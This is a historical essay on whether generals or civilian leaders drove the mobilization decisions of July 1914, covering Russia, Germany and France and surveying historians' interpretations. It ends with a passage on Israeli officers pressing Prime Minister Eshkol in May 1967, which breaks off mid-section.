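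*Tsar and the War*, a 1927 newspaper report of Sazonov's account, says that when Sazonov took the receiver, he did not at first recognize the Tsar's voice, which sounded like that of a man unused to telephones. Sazonov said that he had an urgent report, and Nicholas agreed to receive him at three. The account, at least as the newspaper summarized it, leaves out the generals' own failed attempt to persuade the Tsar. But it does say that Sazonov went to see Nicholas after Yanushkevich told him that Russia's only safety lay in mobilizing all its forces at once.

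Dobrorolsky also says that Yanushkevich prepared Sazonov for the audience and wanted him to stress the political danger of partial mobilization. The danger was that the Kaiser might use the delay to extract a promise of neutrality from France, then declare war while Russia was only partly mobilized. This was an odd argument for a soldier to give a foreign minister, who was far better placed to judge what France would do. The surviving accounts of the audience do not show Sazonov using it.

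Sazonov found Nicholas tired and anxious. General Ilya Tatishchev, who had served for years as the Tsar's representative with the Kaiser, was about to leave for Berlin and sat in on the meeting. Sazonov doubted that Tatishchev could still get there. A telegram had arrived that morning in which the Kaiser said that he could not go on mediating if Russia kept mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, and that the Tsar would bear the responsibility for peace or war. It offended Nicholas. "He asks me to do the impossible", he said, complaining that the Kaiser had forgotten that Austria had mobilized first. Nicholas said that stopping now would leave Russia disarmed in front of Austria, which "would be madness".

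This was only partly fair. Austria-Hungary had mobilized first, but it had called up eight corps, about half its army, for the war with Serbia, while Russia's partial mobilization covered thirteen. Austria-Hungary did not order general mobilization until the following day.

Sazonov gave the Tsar two main arguments. The first, according to Martel, was that the Germans had made war almost inevitable, because they could easily have brought Austria to reason if they had wanted peace. The second was that if war was coming, Russia should do everything necessary to meet it "fully armed and under conditions most favorable to us". This was the staff's argument without the points about railways. Sazonov also tried to ease the Tsar's conscience, telling him that neither God nor later generations could hold him responsible for the bloodshed. In an often-quoted version, Nicholas protested about the "thousands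 and thousands of men" who would be sent to their deaths. At last he said, pronouncing each word with difficulty, "It only remains for us to prepare to repel an aggression."

Almost all the evidence for what the two men said comes from Sazonov, since the diary's version must also have come from him. The Bolsheviks shot both Nicholas and Tatishchev in July 1918. The Tsar recorded the visit, a walk, the heat and a delightful bathe in the sea in his own diary, but not the argument.

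Sazonov immediately telephoned Yanushkevich, who had promised earlier to smash his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again. In the diary, Sazonov tells him that he can now do so. In Dobrorolsky's memoir, Sazonov tells him to give his orders and then disappear for the rest of the day. The two versions broadly agree. Dobrorolsky puts the call at about one o'clock, which must be wrong if the audience began at three. He says the order left the telegraph office a few minutes after six, about an hour after the official decree.

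### How much the generals' advice counted

Setting out who wanted what on each day makes the pattern easier to see.

| Time | Yanushkevich's staff | Sazonov | The Tsar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–27 July | General mobilization, with Yanushkevich coming round to it | Partial | Approves partial in principle |
| 29 July, evening | General | General | Approves general, then cancels it |
| 30 July, midday | General | General, but not yet heard | Keeps partial |
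| 30 July, afternoon | General | General, in person | Orders general |

Nicholas never approved general mobilization while Sazonov opposed it. This fits the view that the generals needed a civilian to make their case, but it doesn't prove that Sazonov's support was decisive. The Kaiser's second telegram had annoyed the Tsar, and Sazonov only had to persuade him to return to general mobilization, which he had approved the day before.

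McMeekin disputes that reluctant civilians gave way to military advice. He argues that partial mobilization was a diplomatic trick to persuade France and Britain that Russia was giving Germany no pretext for war. In his view, Russia's leaders knowingly chose a European war on 29 July, when the Tsar signed the general order on the unanimous advice of his counsellors. He relies on Dobrorolsky's remark that war was already "a settled matter" after the meetings of 24 and 25 July. Tarasov objects that this wording comes from the French and German translations. The Russian original is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to saying that war was now bound to come, and could even mean that Germany had settled the question. Tarasov also suspects hindsight, because Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one officer who had understood from the start. If Nicholas had chosen war on the 29th, it is hard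 to explain why one telegram from the Kaiser made him cancel the order that night.

After the war, German writers often said that Russia's generals had pushed the Tsar and his ministers into general mobilization. Sazonov's public statement of 2 August 1914 did not mention the generals. He said that the failure of Russia's peace proposals "compelled us to extend the scope of our precautionary military measures" (Sazonov 1914, in *The July Crisis*). He was defending his government the day after Germany declared war, so he had good reason to blame foreign governments and no reason to mention a dispute over mobilization plans.

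Sazonov and Dobrorolsky both say that Yanushkevich urged general mobilization on Sazonov just before the audience. This is the best-supported point, since they wrote separately and had different reputations to protect. It is harder to say what first changed Sazonov's mind. The staff had been objecting to partial mobilization since 24 July, but he held out until Austria-Hungary declared war, so events abroad probably did more than the officers to convince him that a general war was coming. The officers persuaded him that, if it was, partial mobilization would be worse than useless.

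## Did Germany's general staff undercut its chancellor?

On 30 July 1914 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary to stop its army at Belgrade and accept mediation, while Moltke, chief of the general staff, urged it to mobilize against Russia at once and promised that Germany would follow. Moltke had no authority to promise this, and it made the chancellor's advice much easier to ignore. But Austria-Hungary would probably have refused mediation anyway, and Bethmann had encouraged its leaders to fight by promising them German support on 6 July.

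### The Kaiser wants to stop at Belgrade

Kaiser Wilhelm II had called for a reckoning with Serbia all month, but when he returned from a cruise and read its conciliatory reply to the ultimatum, he thought every reason for war had gone. Rauchensteiner reports in *The First World War* that Wilhelm noted on the dispatch from Vienna that the Austro-Hungarian envoy could have stayed in Belgrade. On 28 July he proposed that the Austrians occupy the Serbian capital, just across the border, and hold it as a guarantee while the powers negotiated, a plan that became known as the "Halt in Belgrade". Rauchensteiner cannot say why Wilhelm changed his mind. The Kaiser may have grasped the risk, begun to fear Britain, or simply wanted to look peaceful.

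Bethmann passed on the idea that night, after Austria-Hungary had declared war. He told the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, to avoid giving the impression that Germany wished to hold Austria back. Jarausch (2012), in *The illusion of limited war*, describes the proposal as a peaceful alternative, or an alibi if everything else failed. Bethmann also insisted that responsibility for a wider war "should, in all circumstances, fall upon Russia". The chancellor had therefore weakened a German call for restraint before the general staff did anything to undermine it.

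### Moltke's memorandum

On 29 July Moltke sent Bethmann a memorandum headed "An appraisal of the political situation", published in translation as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914). Most of it was political appraisal, which was not a chief of staff's job. Moltke wrote that Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight army corps against Serbia and that Russia was preparing to mobilize twelve. He argued that Austria-Hungary could not invade Serbia with such a force behind it, so it would have to mobilize the rest of its army too. It would then clash with Russia, Germany would have to help Austria-Hungary, and France would have to help Russia. Moltke thought only a miracle could prevent this war, which he expected to destroy, "for decades to come, almost all of European civilization".

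His military argument took up only the last few lines. He argued that as Russia and France kept preparing, they would be able to mobilize faster than Germany, so the situation was "becoming less and less favorable by the day". He wanted to know as soon as possible whether the two countries were willing to risk a war with Germany. He did not openly ask for mobilization, though it was hard to see what else would address his concern.

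Delay would have hurt Germany under the plan Moltke meant to use. Stone cites an Austrian report of 1912 in which Moltke said he hoped to beat the enemy in the west in four to five weeks before sending troops east. The faster Russia got ready, the less of that time he would have. But he gave Bethmann no figures, so the chancellor could not tell from the memorandum whether the military loss from another day of diplomacy would be large or trivial.

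Moltke had also wanted a war for reasons unrelated to that week's events. In the spring, according to Jarausch, he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany must fight a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. A Bavarian report from Berlin at the end of July recorded that months earlier he had called the moment uniquely favourable, because Germany had better artillery and rifles and the French army was poorly trained. In the memorandum, Moltke warned Bethmann of a danger that was growing by the day, but did not include these earlier reasons for war.

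### Moltke changes sides

The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was at first more impatient than Moltke. On 29 July he wanted the government to proclaim a "state of imminent danger of war", which would have let the army begin preparations just short of mobilization. Moltke asked only for soldiers to guard important railway works, and Bethmann sided with him. When the generals raised mobilization, Bethmann answered that Britain would tolerate it only if Russia had mobilized first. According to Jarausch, both generals gave way for the time being but made Bethmann send St Petersburg the warning that alarmed Sazonov and send Paris a similar one.

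Bethmann changed course on the night of 29–30 July, after the German ambassador in London reported that Britain would stand aside from a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia but might have to act quickly if Germany and France joined in. Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War* that the report destroyed the main assumption on which Germany and Austria-Hungary had planned their war. At about three in the morning, Bethmann sent Vienna two telegrams that were far sharper than anything he had sent before.

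Moltke reversed course a few hours later. At noon on 30 July Russia announced its partial mobilization, and that afternoon, according to Martel, Moltke "began to panic" and pleaded with the Austrians to mobilize fully against Russia. The announcement cannot have surprised him much, because he had predicted the measure the day before. Germany's military representative in St Petersburg also telegraphed on the 30th that he thought the Russians had mobilized out of anxiety, without aggressive intentions.

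Two military worries probably explain Moltke's haste. The general staff was receiving reports of Russian preparations near the German frontier, and Conrad's swing group of twelve divisions was bound for Serbia, although Moltke needed it to help hold off the Russians until he had beaten France.

When Moltke asked Austria on 30 July to mobilize its entire army, he knew what would follow. He had written the day before that "the moment Austria mobilizes its entire army, a clash with Russia is inevitable".

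### Two channels to Vienna

Bethmann wrote to Berchtold through Tschirschky, and Moltke wrote to Conrad. On 30 July their messages ran as follows.

| Time | Bethmann to Berchtold | Moltke to Conrad |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 a.m. | Accept mediation after occupying Belgrade. Germany refuses to let Vienna drag it into a world war against its advice. | – |
| Afternoon | – | Mobilize against Russia at once. Germany will do the same. |
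| 9 p.m. | Accept the British proposal for mediation. | – |
| 11.20 p.m. | Tschirschky is not to deliver the nine o'clock message for now. | – |

Correspondence between the two chiefs of staff was supposed to go through the politicians. Stone found from notes on their earlier letters that each side showed its own to its emperor and foreign ministry before sending them. He thinks military minds intimidated the German politicians more than the Austrian ones. Even so, Moltke had gone too far, and Jarausch calls his telegram "unauthorized". Moltke also gave political advice. According to Rauchensteiner in *The First World War*, he wanted Austria-Hungary to offer Italy the largest possible concessions and the world to see Russia as the aggressor.

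Conrad showed Moltke's telegram to Berchtold on 31 July. Berchtold received Bethmann's plea for moderation at about the same time. In Conrad's memoirs, Berchtold exclaims, "Who rules in Berlin, Bethmann or Moltke?" Conrad had good reason to enjoy the story, but the documents confirm that the two messages conflicted. Stone adds that Berchtold could have asked the same question about himself and Conrad. In the memoirs, Berchtold also says that he had begun to fear Germany was backing out, and that he now had the most reassuring statement possible from its highest military authority.

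Berchtold never received Bethmann's nine o'clock appeal. To explain why he had suspended it, Bethmann drafted a message telling Tschirschky that the general staff had just reported military preparations in the east which forced a quicker decision. He instead sent a message that gave a conciliatory telegram from King George V as the reason. By Martel's timings, Bethmann learned of the King's telegram from the Kaiser's brother at 1.15 a.m., almost two hours after suspending the appeal, so the unsent draft must be closer to the truth. He presumably did not want to admit to Vienna that his own general staff had interrupted his diplomacy.

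### What the messages changed

Bethmann's early telegrams softened Vienna's tone somewhat. Berchtold, "pale and silent", heard them from Tschirschky over breakfast on 30 July. He then told the Russians that he would discuss their differences amicably, but he would not give up any of the demands on Serbia.

On 31 July the common ministerial council discussed the British proposal. Berchtold reported that Emperor Franz Joseph wanted a polite answer that avoided accepting its substance, and said that occupying Belgrade would gain the empire nothing, even if Russia agreed to it. Tisza, who had held out longest against the war, now suggested accepting mediation in principle, on condition that the campaign in Serbia continued and Russia stopped mobilizing. The council agreed unanimously, rejecting the scheme that the Kaiser and Bethmann had both recommended. Berchtold's and Tisza's arguments did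 not depend on Moltke.

Moltke's advice to mobilize was also largely redundant. During the night of 29 to 30 July, before he sent it, the war ministry in Vienna told the financial authorities that war with Russia was certain. By 30 July Conrad and Berchtold were discussing only which day to mobilize. Conrad said that 31 July would be better but that 1 August would do, although his own railway chief had named 1 August as the more suitable date. Stone suspects that Conrad wanted to leave Berchtold less time to negotiate. Moltke's telegram may have settled the choice of 31 July.

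Moltke's message to Vienna did not influence Russia either. The Tsar agreed to general mobilization on the afternoon of 30 July, before Vienna could act on it.

Moltke undermined Bethmann's one means of pressure on Vienna. Austria-Hungary could not fight Russia alone, so the chancellor's refusal to be dragged into a world war was a serious threat, provided Vienna believed it. Berchtold did not need to believe it once he had a promise of unconditional support from the head of the German army. Vienna might also have ignored a firm and united warning from Berlin, but it never received one.

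### The secret move on Liège

Bethmann was also short of time, for a reason he seems to have learned very late. The original Schlieffen Plan sent the army through the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke decided to leave the Netherlands neutral because, Stone explains, he thought Germany would need it as an economic outlet. His armies then had to pass through a narrow stretch of Belgium south of the Dutch border, where a ring of forts at Liège guarded the railways they needed. So Moltke planned to seize the city by surprise in the first days of mobilization, using brigades stationed nearby that would not wait for all their reservists.

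Bethmann knew that the army meant to go through Belgium. Moltke had drafted the demand for passage on 26 July. Three days later, shortly before he learned of Britain's warning, Bethmann told the British ambassador that if Britain stayed neutral, Germany would take no French territory in Europe and would respect the integrity of the Netherlands. He said only that French actions might force Germany to take countermeasures in Belgium. Jarausch notes that his careful silence about Belgian sovereignty revealed the intended invasion. But Bethmann apparently did not hear about the plan for a surprise attack on Liège until 31 July.

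The move on Liège greatly shortened the time the chancellor had to negotiate. German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* gives 2 August as the first day of mobilization. German troops crossed the Belgian frontier on 4 August, but the main armies did not begin their general advance until 18 August. Without the move on Liège, Germany could have mobilized and still had about two weeks to negotiate while its armies assembled, instead of two days. A chancellor who did not know about the move could easily suppose that he would still have some time after agreeing to mobilize.

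Moltke's memorandum about the dangers of delay did not mention Belgium. If he worried that the Belgians were using the time to strengthen Liège, he did not tell the chancellor, whose diplomacy was causing the delay.

### 1 August: the army cannot turn round

On the evening of 30 July the generals demanded a deadline for deciding on mobilization, and Bethmann agreed to noon the next day. News of Russia's general mobilization arrived on the morning of 31 July. Germany proclaimed the state of imminent danger of war and sent ultimatums to St Petersburg and Paris. Russia had not answered by four o'clock on 1 August, and Falkenhayn persuaded Bethmann to go with him to the Kaiser. According to Martel, Wilhelm signed the mobilization order at five, and Bethmann signed it too.

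Soon afterwards a telegram from the ambassador in London suggested that Britain would stay neutral, and might keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was overjoyed and, according to HistoryNet, told Moltke, "We simply march the whole of our army to the east!" Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year to complete and an army sent east without them would be a disorganized mob with no supplies. According to Chicago Boyz (2018), the Kaiser answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to Helmuth von Moltke the elder, the chief of staff who had beaten France in 1870. Most of this dialogue comes from the younger Moltke's own account, which he wrote that November after losing his post.

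Nobody could have planned a new deployment for the whole army that evening, and Moltke had no alternative ready because he had cancelled the eastern plan in 1913. Even so, he may have overstated the difficulty. After the war Hermann von Staabs, who had run the general staff's railway section, wrote a book to show that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by mid-August, leaving three to face France. But Staabs was defending his department's reputation, which Moltke's answer had damaged, and he claimed less than the Kaiser had demanded, which was to send the whole army east.

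The Kaiser could still stop his army, even if he could not turn it round. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* reports that he forbade the troops to enter Luxembourg, whose railways they needed for the attack in the west, until he knew where Britain stood. A telegram from George V then made clear there had been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want." Moltke had taken office on condition that the Kaiser interfere less in the army's manoeuvres, but here Wilhelm interfered in a real war and held the troops back for some hours.

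If London's offer had been genuine, Germany's leaders would have had a good political reason to leave France alone but no military plan for doing so. Bethmann could have asked years earlier whether such a plan existed.

### Overruled, or managing the blame?

Several observers at the time thought the soldiers were pushing Bethmann aside. The Saxon envoy in Berlin reported that Moltke favoured war while the chancellor held back, and the Württemberg envoy saw control slipping from the diplomats to the soldiers. A nationalist pamphleteer, Franz Sonntag, later attacked Bethmann for resisting mobilization and costing the army two precious days. Because Sonntag meant this as an insult, it is useful evidence that Bethmann did resist. Jarausch blames the system more than Bethmann. The Kaiser's power of command reduced the chancellor to one adviser among several, and the soldiers had a stronger claim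 on Wilhelm's attention. According to Mombauer, Wilhelm despised civilians, and so did most officers. Wilhelm Groener, a general staff officer, admitted in his memoirs that the army's hostility to diplomats had gone too far.

Jarausch goes further and says that Germany declared war and invaded Belgium over Bethmann's strongest protests. This is hard to accept without qualification, because Bethmann signed the mobilization order. The declaration of war on Russia was ready that afternoon, and by then he had known about the planned attack on Liège for a day.

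On the other reading, Bethmann and Moltke wanted much the same thing and differed over the timing. Bethmann told the Kaiser that "in all events Russia must ruthlessly be put into the wrong". He negotiated secretly with Albert Südekum, a Social Democratic deputy, to ensure that the party would not oppose a war that looked defensive. When the generals wanted to mobilize, he objected that Russia had to do it first. Even in his most urgent appeal to Vienna, which was suspended, he complained that if Austria-Hungary refused everything, Germany could hardly go on blaming Russia, and its position before its own people would become untenable.

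For most of the week, Bethmann's conduct fits both readings, since he would have waited for Russia whether he hoped for peace or wanted Russia to take the blame. The best test is 30 July, when he pressed Vienna to accept terms that might have ended the crisis. That would have been a foolish risk if he wanted war and needed only a pretext. He may also have talked about blame to persuade Berchtold, who was unlikely to respond to an appeal for peace. The same day he told the Prussian ministers that "we have lost control and the landslide has begun", but that he would keep trying until Vienna rejected his proposal.

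Bethmann Hollweg most likely wanted to avoid a war that included Britain, but was much less determined to avoid one with only Russia and France. Jarausch, using the diary of Bethmann's assistant Kurt Riezler, finds that he had accepted the risk of such a continental war in early July, partly because the general staff promised a good chance of winning. In 1918 Bethmann conceded that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive, and recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

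No one knows how far Bethmann would have gone in defying Moltke and Falkenhayn. He had promised them a decision by noon on 31 July, and he learned of Russia's full mobilization before then, which settled the question. If the Tsar had resisted full mobilization for one more day, Bethmann would have had to tell them either to mobilize against a Russia that had not fully mobilized or to keep waiting.

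## Did generals or civilians bring about the war of 1914?

Monarchs and civilian ministers chose the confrontation that led to war in 1914. Generals had more influence over how fast the confrontation moved, and their war plans left few ways of stopping it. Historians who seem to disagree about the blame are often explaining different decisions, such as risking a confrontation in July, mobilizing on a particular day, or choosing the war plans years earlier.

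### The main explanations

The German historian Gerhard Ritter held that military planning had overpowered statesmanship, and that Bethmann Hollweg had no means of resisting the technical demands of the Schlieffen Plan. Barbara Tuchman popularized the idea in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which rulers try to back away but "the pull of military schedules" drags them forward. The idea still has followers. In *War by train timetable*, an essay written during the 2026 war with Iran, Ham traces the problem to 1889, when the Kaiser and his army chiefs shut parliament and the war ministry out of war planning. Ham concludes that German officers had extraordinary power over when, and even whether, their country fought.

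The American political scientists Snyder and Van Evera put more weight on a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage in war. In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) argues that entrenchment and accurate fire gave defenders a huge advantage, which should have made Europe stable. But the powers planned to attack anyway, so they all feared invasion. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, he suggests that armies choose doctrines to suit their own needs as organizations more than the available weapons. Van Evera finds the same faith in attack among civilians and the public, and considers it a principal cause of the war.

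Fritz Fischer, whose books started a fierce argument in West Germany in the 1960s, blamed German policy as a whole. He thought the generals and the chancellor both accepted war and differed mainly over how to make Russia look guilty. Annika Mombauer's biography of Moltke stresses how much he personally wanted war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several capitals, including Belgrade.

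Marc Trachtenberg has long argued that civilians understood what mobilization meant and did not lose control to their generals. He defended much of that case against two critics, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, in a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*

### Who chose confrontation

Generals had often asked for war without getting it. On 8 December 1912 Moltke told the Kaiser's "war council" that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", but Germany stayed at peace for almost twenty months. As late as 4 June 1914, according to Jarausch, Bethmann rejected a preventive attack because it "would topple several thrones". A month later he promised to support Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened. Moltke's opinion had not changed, but the murder in Sarajevo had given Germany a quarrel in which its ally was certain to fight.

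The general staff still helped form the opinions of the men who decided. Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years. Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the German foreign office, received two staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power, just before he first met Berchtold's envoy Hoyos. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Jagow, who had accepted Moltke's forecast, predicted that Russia would crush Germany in a few years. He drew his own political conclusion from it, writing that he did not want a preventive war but that "if the conflict should offer itself, we ought not to shirk it".

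Thomas Otte, however, argued in 2014 that Bethmann gave no thought to preventive war and only wanted to confine the conflict to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Trachtenberg considers the evidence against this irrefutable. The evidence about the foreign office nearly is, because Jagow wrote during the crisis. The evidence about Bethmann is a little weaker, since his plainest admission dates from 1918, when he had reason to share the blame with "the generals".

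The forecast of decline was also partly a political matter. Niall Ferguson points out that Germany was spending only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence and could have afforded more, but domestic politics and institutions prevented it. If so, Germany's political leaders had helped to create the danger they later used to justify taking risks.

The Russian case also fits poorly with the idea that soldiers dragged civilians into a confrontation. In November 1912 the war minister, Sukhomlinov, told the prime minister, Kokovtsov, that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. But in July 1914 he took a hard line in official meetings while trying to let Sazonov know informally how weak the army was. Trachtenberg takes this from Dominic Lieven's *Towards the Flame* (2015) and thinks it shows that the mood in St Petersburg made even a worried war minister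 feel he had to sound confident. Sazonov and Krivoshein therefore chose firmness on political grounds, without a promise of victory from the army.

Trachtenberg finds preventive thinking in Paris and St Petersburg as well as in Berlin, and concludes that such thinking cannot prove Germany chiefly responsible. Copeland answers that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, while France and Russia would have preferred peace and mobilized because they thought war was days away. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there.

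Trachtenberg can cite the French president, Raymond Poincaré, against Schuker. On 6 August Poincaré wrote that the worst thing that could happen was for Germany to accept American mediation, because the peace would leave Germany as strong as ever. This is striking evidence, but he wrote it three days after Germany had declared war on France. He may have been unwilling to stop a war he expected to win without having wanted to start it.

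Fischer's defenders and critics disagree mostly about which governments were to blame. Their dispute does little to shift responsibility from governments to armies, because Fischer and Clark both describe political leaders, most of them civilians, who accepted the risk of a European war for political ends.

### Who set the timing

Officers had more influence over the pace, because they told the politicians how much each day mattered. Van Evera collects their warnings from several capitals and finds that the officers counted in days or even hours. He thinks this made sense only to people who believed a small head start could win a war.

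Some of the reasoning behind that belief was very poor. Ferdinand Foch, a French general and military teacher, claimed that better firearms helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. But the attackers' advantage is still only two to one, and Foch ignored that defenders can shoot from cover at men crossing open ground.

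Van Evera also estimates that mobilizing first could give a government a head start of two to four days at most, allowing for the time a rival needed to respond. Russia began sending orders for its preparatory measures on the afternoon of 25 July, and German intelligence was sure of them by the afternoon of the 27th. Russia ordered general mobilization at about six in the evening on 30 July, and Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning. The Prussian war minister, Falkenhayn, at one point thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other times he was more impatient. Much of the head start that frightened the generals was therefore within a delay that one of them had considered tolerable.

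The offensive theory is hard to apply to Moltke. Stig Förster's research, which Trachtenberg uses, shows that some general staff studies had judged the destruction of the French army in one great encirclement "absolutely unachievable". In May 1914 Conrad asked Moltke what he would do if the attack in the west failed and the Russians came from the east. Moltke shrugged, promised to do his best and admitted that the German army was not superior to the French. He had little confidence in a quick victory, but he wanted an early war because he expected a later one to go worse. The theory better describes the chancellor, Bethmann, who spoke of war as a "brief storm". Moltke had access to gloomier assessments, and Bethmann would have benefited a good deal from hearing them.

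Fischer argued that the German generals were impatient in the last days of July because they wanted to start the war. Ulrich Trumpener's study of German intelligence supports a more sympathetic reading, since it shows that the generals were receiving frequent and fairly accurate reports of Russian preparations. Clark and Trachtenberg therefore give great weight to the measures Russia approved on 24 and 25 July. But if Heywood and Menning are right that Russia was not yet ordering units towards the frontier, these first steps may have been less threatening than Clark suggests. Even so, by the end of the month the German generals were responding to real preparations, whether or not they also wanted war.

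Political leaders could resist this pressure for a time. The Tsar cancelled a general mobilization, Bethmann put off his generals until Russia had mobilized, and Berchtold rushed to declare war on Serbia against Conrad's advice. Trachtenberg also disputes the view that military timetables overran diplomacy. He accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short talks that might have succeeded, but he thinks the talks became serious only because armies were preparing. He says Bethmann began pressing Vienna in the early hours of 30 July because he had learned of Russia's partial mobilization. Rauchensteiner attributes the change to the warning from London. Both pieces of news reached Berlin on 29 July, so it is very hard to tell which one moved him. Oddly, as Trachtenberg notes, Clark's book omits Bethmann's appeal to Vienna.

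### Paris: the same argument, a different answer

French generals were at least as eager as German ones. Edouard de Castelnau, the army's second-ranking officer, told political leaders during the crisis that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. He did not tell them that, on technical military grounds, he would have preferred to wait another year. On 30 July the Russian military attaché saw "unconcealed joy" at the French general staff.

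The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, argued against delay more precisely than Moltke did. He warned the cabinet that once Germany had begun to prepare, France would lose "ten to twelve miles" of territory for each day it put off calling up reservists. The figure comes from his memoirs. Van Evera dates the warning to 29 July, but historians usually place it on the 31st. Joffre also feared that the Germans were mobilizing in secret. A report from the French ambassador in Berlin, dated 21 July, mysteriously reached him only on the 28th, and it persuaded him that they had been mobilizing for a week.

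The ministers had already chosen to give up some ground. On 30 July they forbade any soldier or patrol to cross a line running from Hussigny, near Luxembourg, to Delle, on the Swiss border. The British official history, *Military Operations*, puts this line an average of ten kilometres inside France and says the government wanted to avoid a frontier incident. By Joffre's figure, a little more than half a day's delay would lose the same distance. The comparison is inexact, because the order only held troops back, while Joffre was talking about where the whole army would assemble. But ministers willing to leave a strip of France unguarded for political reasons were unlikely to panic at his figure. They did not order general mobilization until 1 August, after Germany had sent its ultimatums.

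Notes of the cabinet meeting on 30 July give public opinion, rather than pacifism, as the reason for this: "let the Germans put themselves in the wrong". The same day, the French urged the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations while continuing them. France had also been taking preliminary military measures since 25 July and trying to hide them.

The French case shows that a government could hear a specific and alarming warning about delay and still put politics first. French ministers had an easier task than Bethmann, however, because their plan did not require an attack as soon as the army mobilized. They also benefited from waiting, since Britain was more likely to help France if Germany attacked first. Bethmann also wanted his enemy to move first, but the plan he had to use sent the army into neutral Belgium within days.

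### Who closed off the last exits

The strongest evidence for Ritter's argument is how the army's plans limited the Kaiser and Bethmann. By 1 August the Kaiser could not send his whole army east, because Moltke had dropped the plan for doing so. Bethmann could not negotiate for long after mobilization, because the army had to take Liège by surprise.

Van Evera suspects that the secrecy about Liège did further damage. German diplomats never clearly told Britain or Russia that German mobilization meant war, and he guesses that the officers had kept the reason from the diplomats. British ministers therefore saw little danger in letting Russia mobilize, and spent valuable time on schemes that assumed talks could continue afterwards. His inference fits what Bethmann seems to have known.

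Van Evera includes the Russians among those who did not understand how dangerous mobilization was. Trachtenberg disagrees, citing a Russian document of November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. That advice would make no sense if the Russians had considered these preparations a harmless precaution. Sazonov may have misjudged exactly what German mobilization involved, but he argued that war was almost unavoidable when he asked the Tsar for general mobilization, so he can hardly have thought the step safe. Ignorance of the German plan mattered more in London than in St Petersburg.

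Van Evera doubts that a better Russian plan would have left a way to avoid war, because he believes Germany had apparently decided to attack on learning of the partial mobilization alone. That claim goes further than the evidence, since on the evening of 30 July Bethmann had agreed only to a deadline for making a decision. Van Evera also suggests that Russian officers may have left partial mobilization unplanned because they considered it dangerous, and then exaggerated how hard it would be to improvise. This is more persuasive, though he admits that direct evidence is scarce. If he is right, the officers had settled a political question in advance by leaving civilian leaders without a plan for partial mobilization.

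Civilians share the blame for the plans. *War Planning* describes continuous, often disorderly work, with last-minute reversals, and disputes the image of a single fixed plan. The German plan was revised every year, and at each revision the chancellor could ask for an option for war against Russia alone.

The diplomats had no plan of their own for ending the crisis. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement, such as how Austria-Hungary could obtain satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty. On 31 July Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered to press any reasonable German proposal on France and Russia, and to stand aside if they refused it. By then the German government was learning of Russia's general mobilization. Had Grey made the offer a week earlier, the generals' timetables would have mattered much less.

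### How much responsibility the generals bear

The evidence supports Ritter's account of 1 August much better than any claim that soldiers forced the decisions of early July. Ham is right that German officers had great power over when the country fought, but the Kaiser and Bethmann decided to risk war while Moltke was away from Berlin on a cure. Generals made the war more likely by supplying gloomy forecasts, treating short delays as disasters and leaving their governments with few alternatives. They probably did most to turn a Balkan war into one that included France and Belgium within a week.

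Mombauer's emphasis on Moltke is compatible with this, since a chief of staff who wanted war had little reason to prepare ways of avoiding it. But Mombauer also shows how much Moltke's influence depended on the Kaiser's favour. No chief of staff in 1914 could start a war until a monarch or minister agreed.

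## How did Israel's generals press Eshkol up to 28 May 1967?

Between 23 and 28 May 1967, Israel's senior officers urged Prime Minister Levi Eshkol to attack Egypt, and by the night of 27 May he agreed with them. About half his ministers disagreed, and President Lyndon Johnson had asked Israel not to attack. On 28 May the government decided to keep waiting, and that evening Eshkol had to defend the decision to his angry generals.

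### A defence minister in Ben-Gurion's shadow

When Egyptian troops began moving into Sinai on 14 May, the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, wanted to call up the reserves, but Eshkol at first refused. Military intelligence thought the Egyptian move was a political gesture, but Eshkol was worried. Oren (2003), in *Levi Eshkol, Forgotten Hero*, recounts that when Eshkol's wife Miriam asked why he seemed distracted, he replied, "Don't you realize there's going to be a war?" His ministers were slower to worry, and on 16 May, according to Tablet, the cabinet heard a short report on Sinai and then discussed a junior minister's visit to Poland and ways of streamlining the civil service.

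Eshkol soon agreed to a limited call-up, which Rabin handled cautiously. Rabin told a parliamentary committee on 26 May that the army had quietly summoned about 16,000 men so that the mobilization would not worsen the crisis (Wilson Center, *Protocol number 62 of the Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee*, 1967).

Eshkol's authority over his officers was uncertain. Shalom (2018), in *Political Infighting and Its Effect on Deterrence*, describes how Eshkol, a finance minister who had rarely spoken about defence, took over both the premiership and the defence ministry in 1963 from David Ben-Gurion, who had led Israel through two wars. Ben-Gurion soon turned against him, and wrote in 1965 that recommending Eshkol had been one of his most serious mistakes. Shalom argues that Rabin filled the gap at the defence ministry, and that Eshkol tried and failed to limit his power. Eshkol's military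 secretary, Yisrael Lior, remembered Rabin as "the strongest man in the IDF" (Israel Defense Forces).

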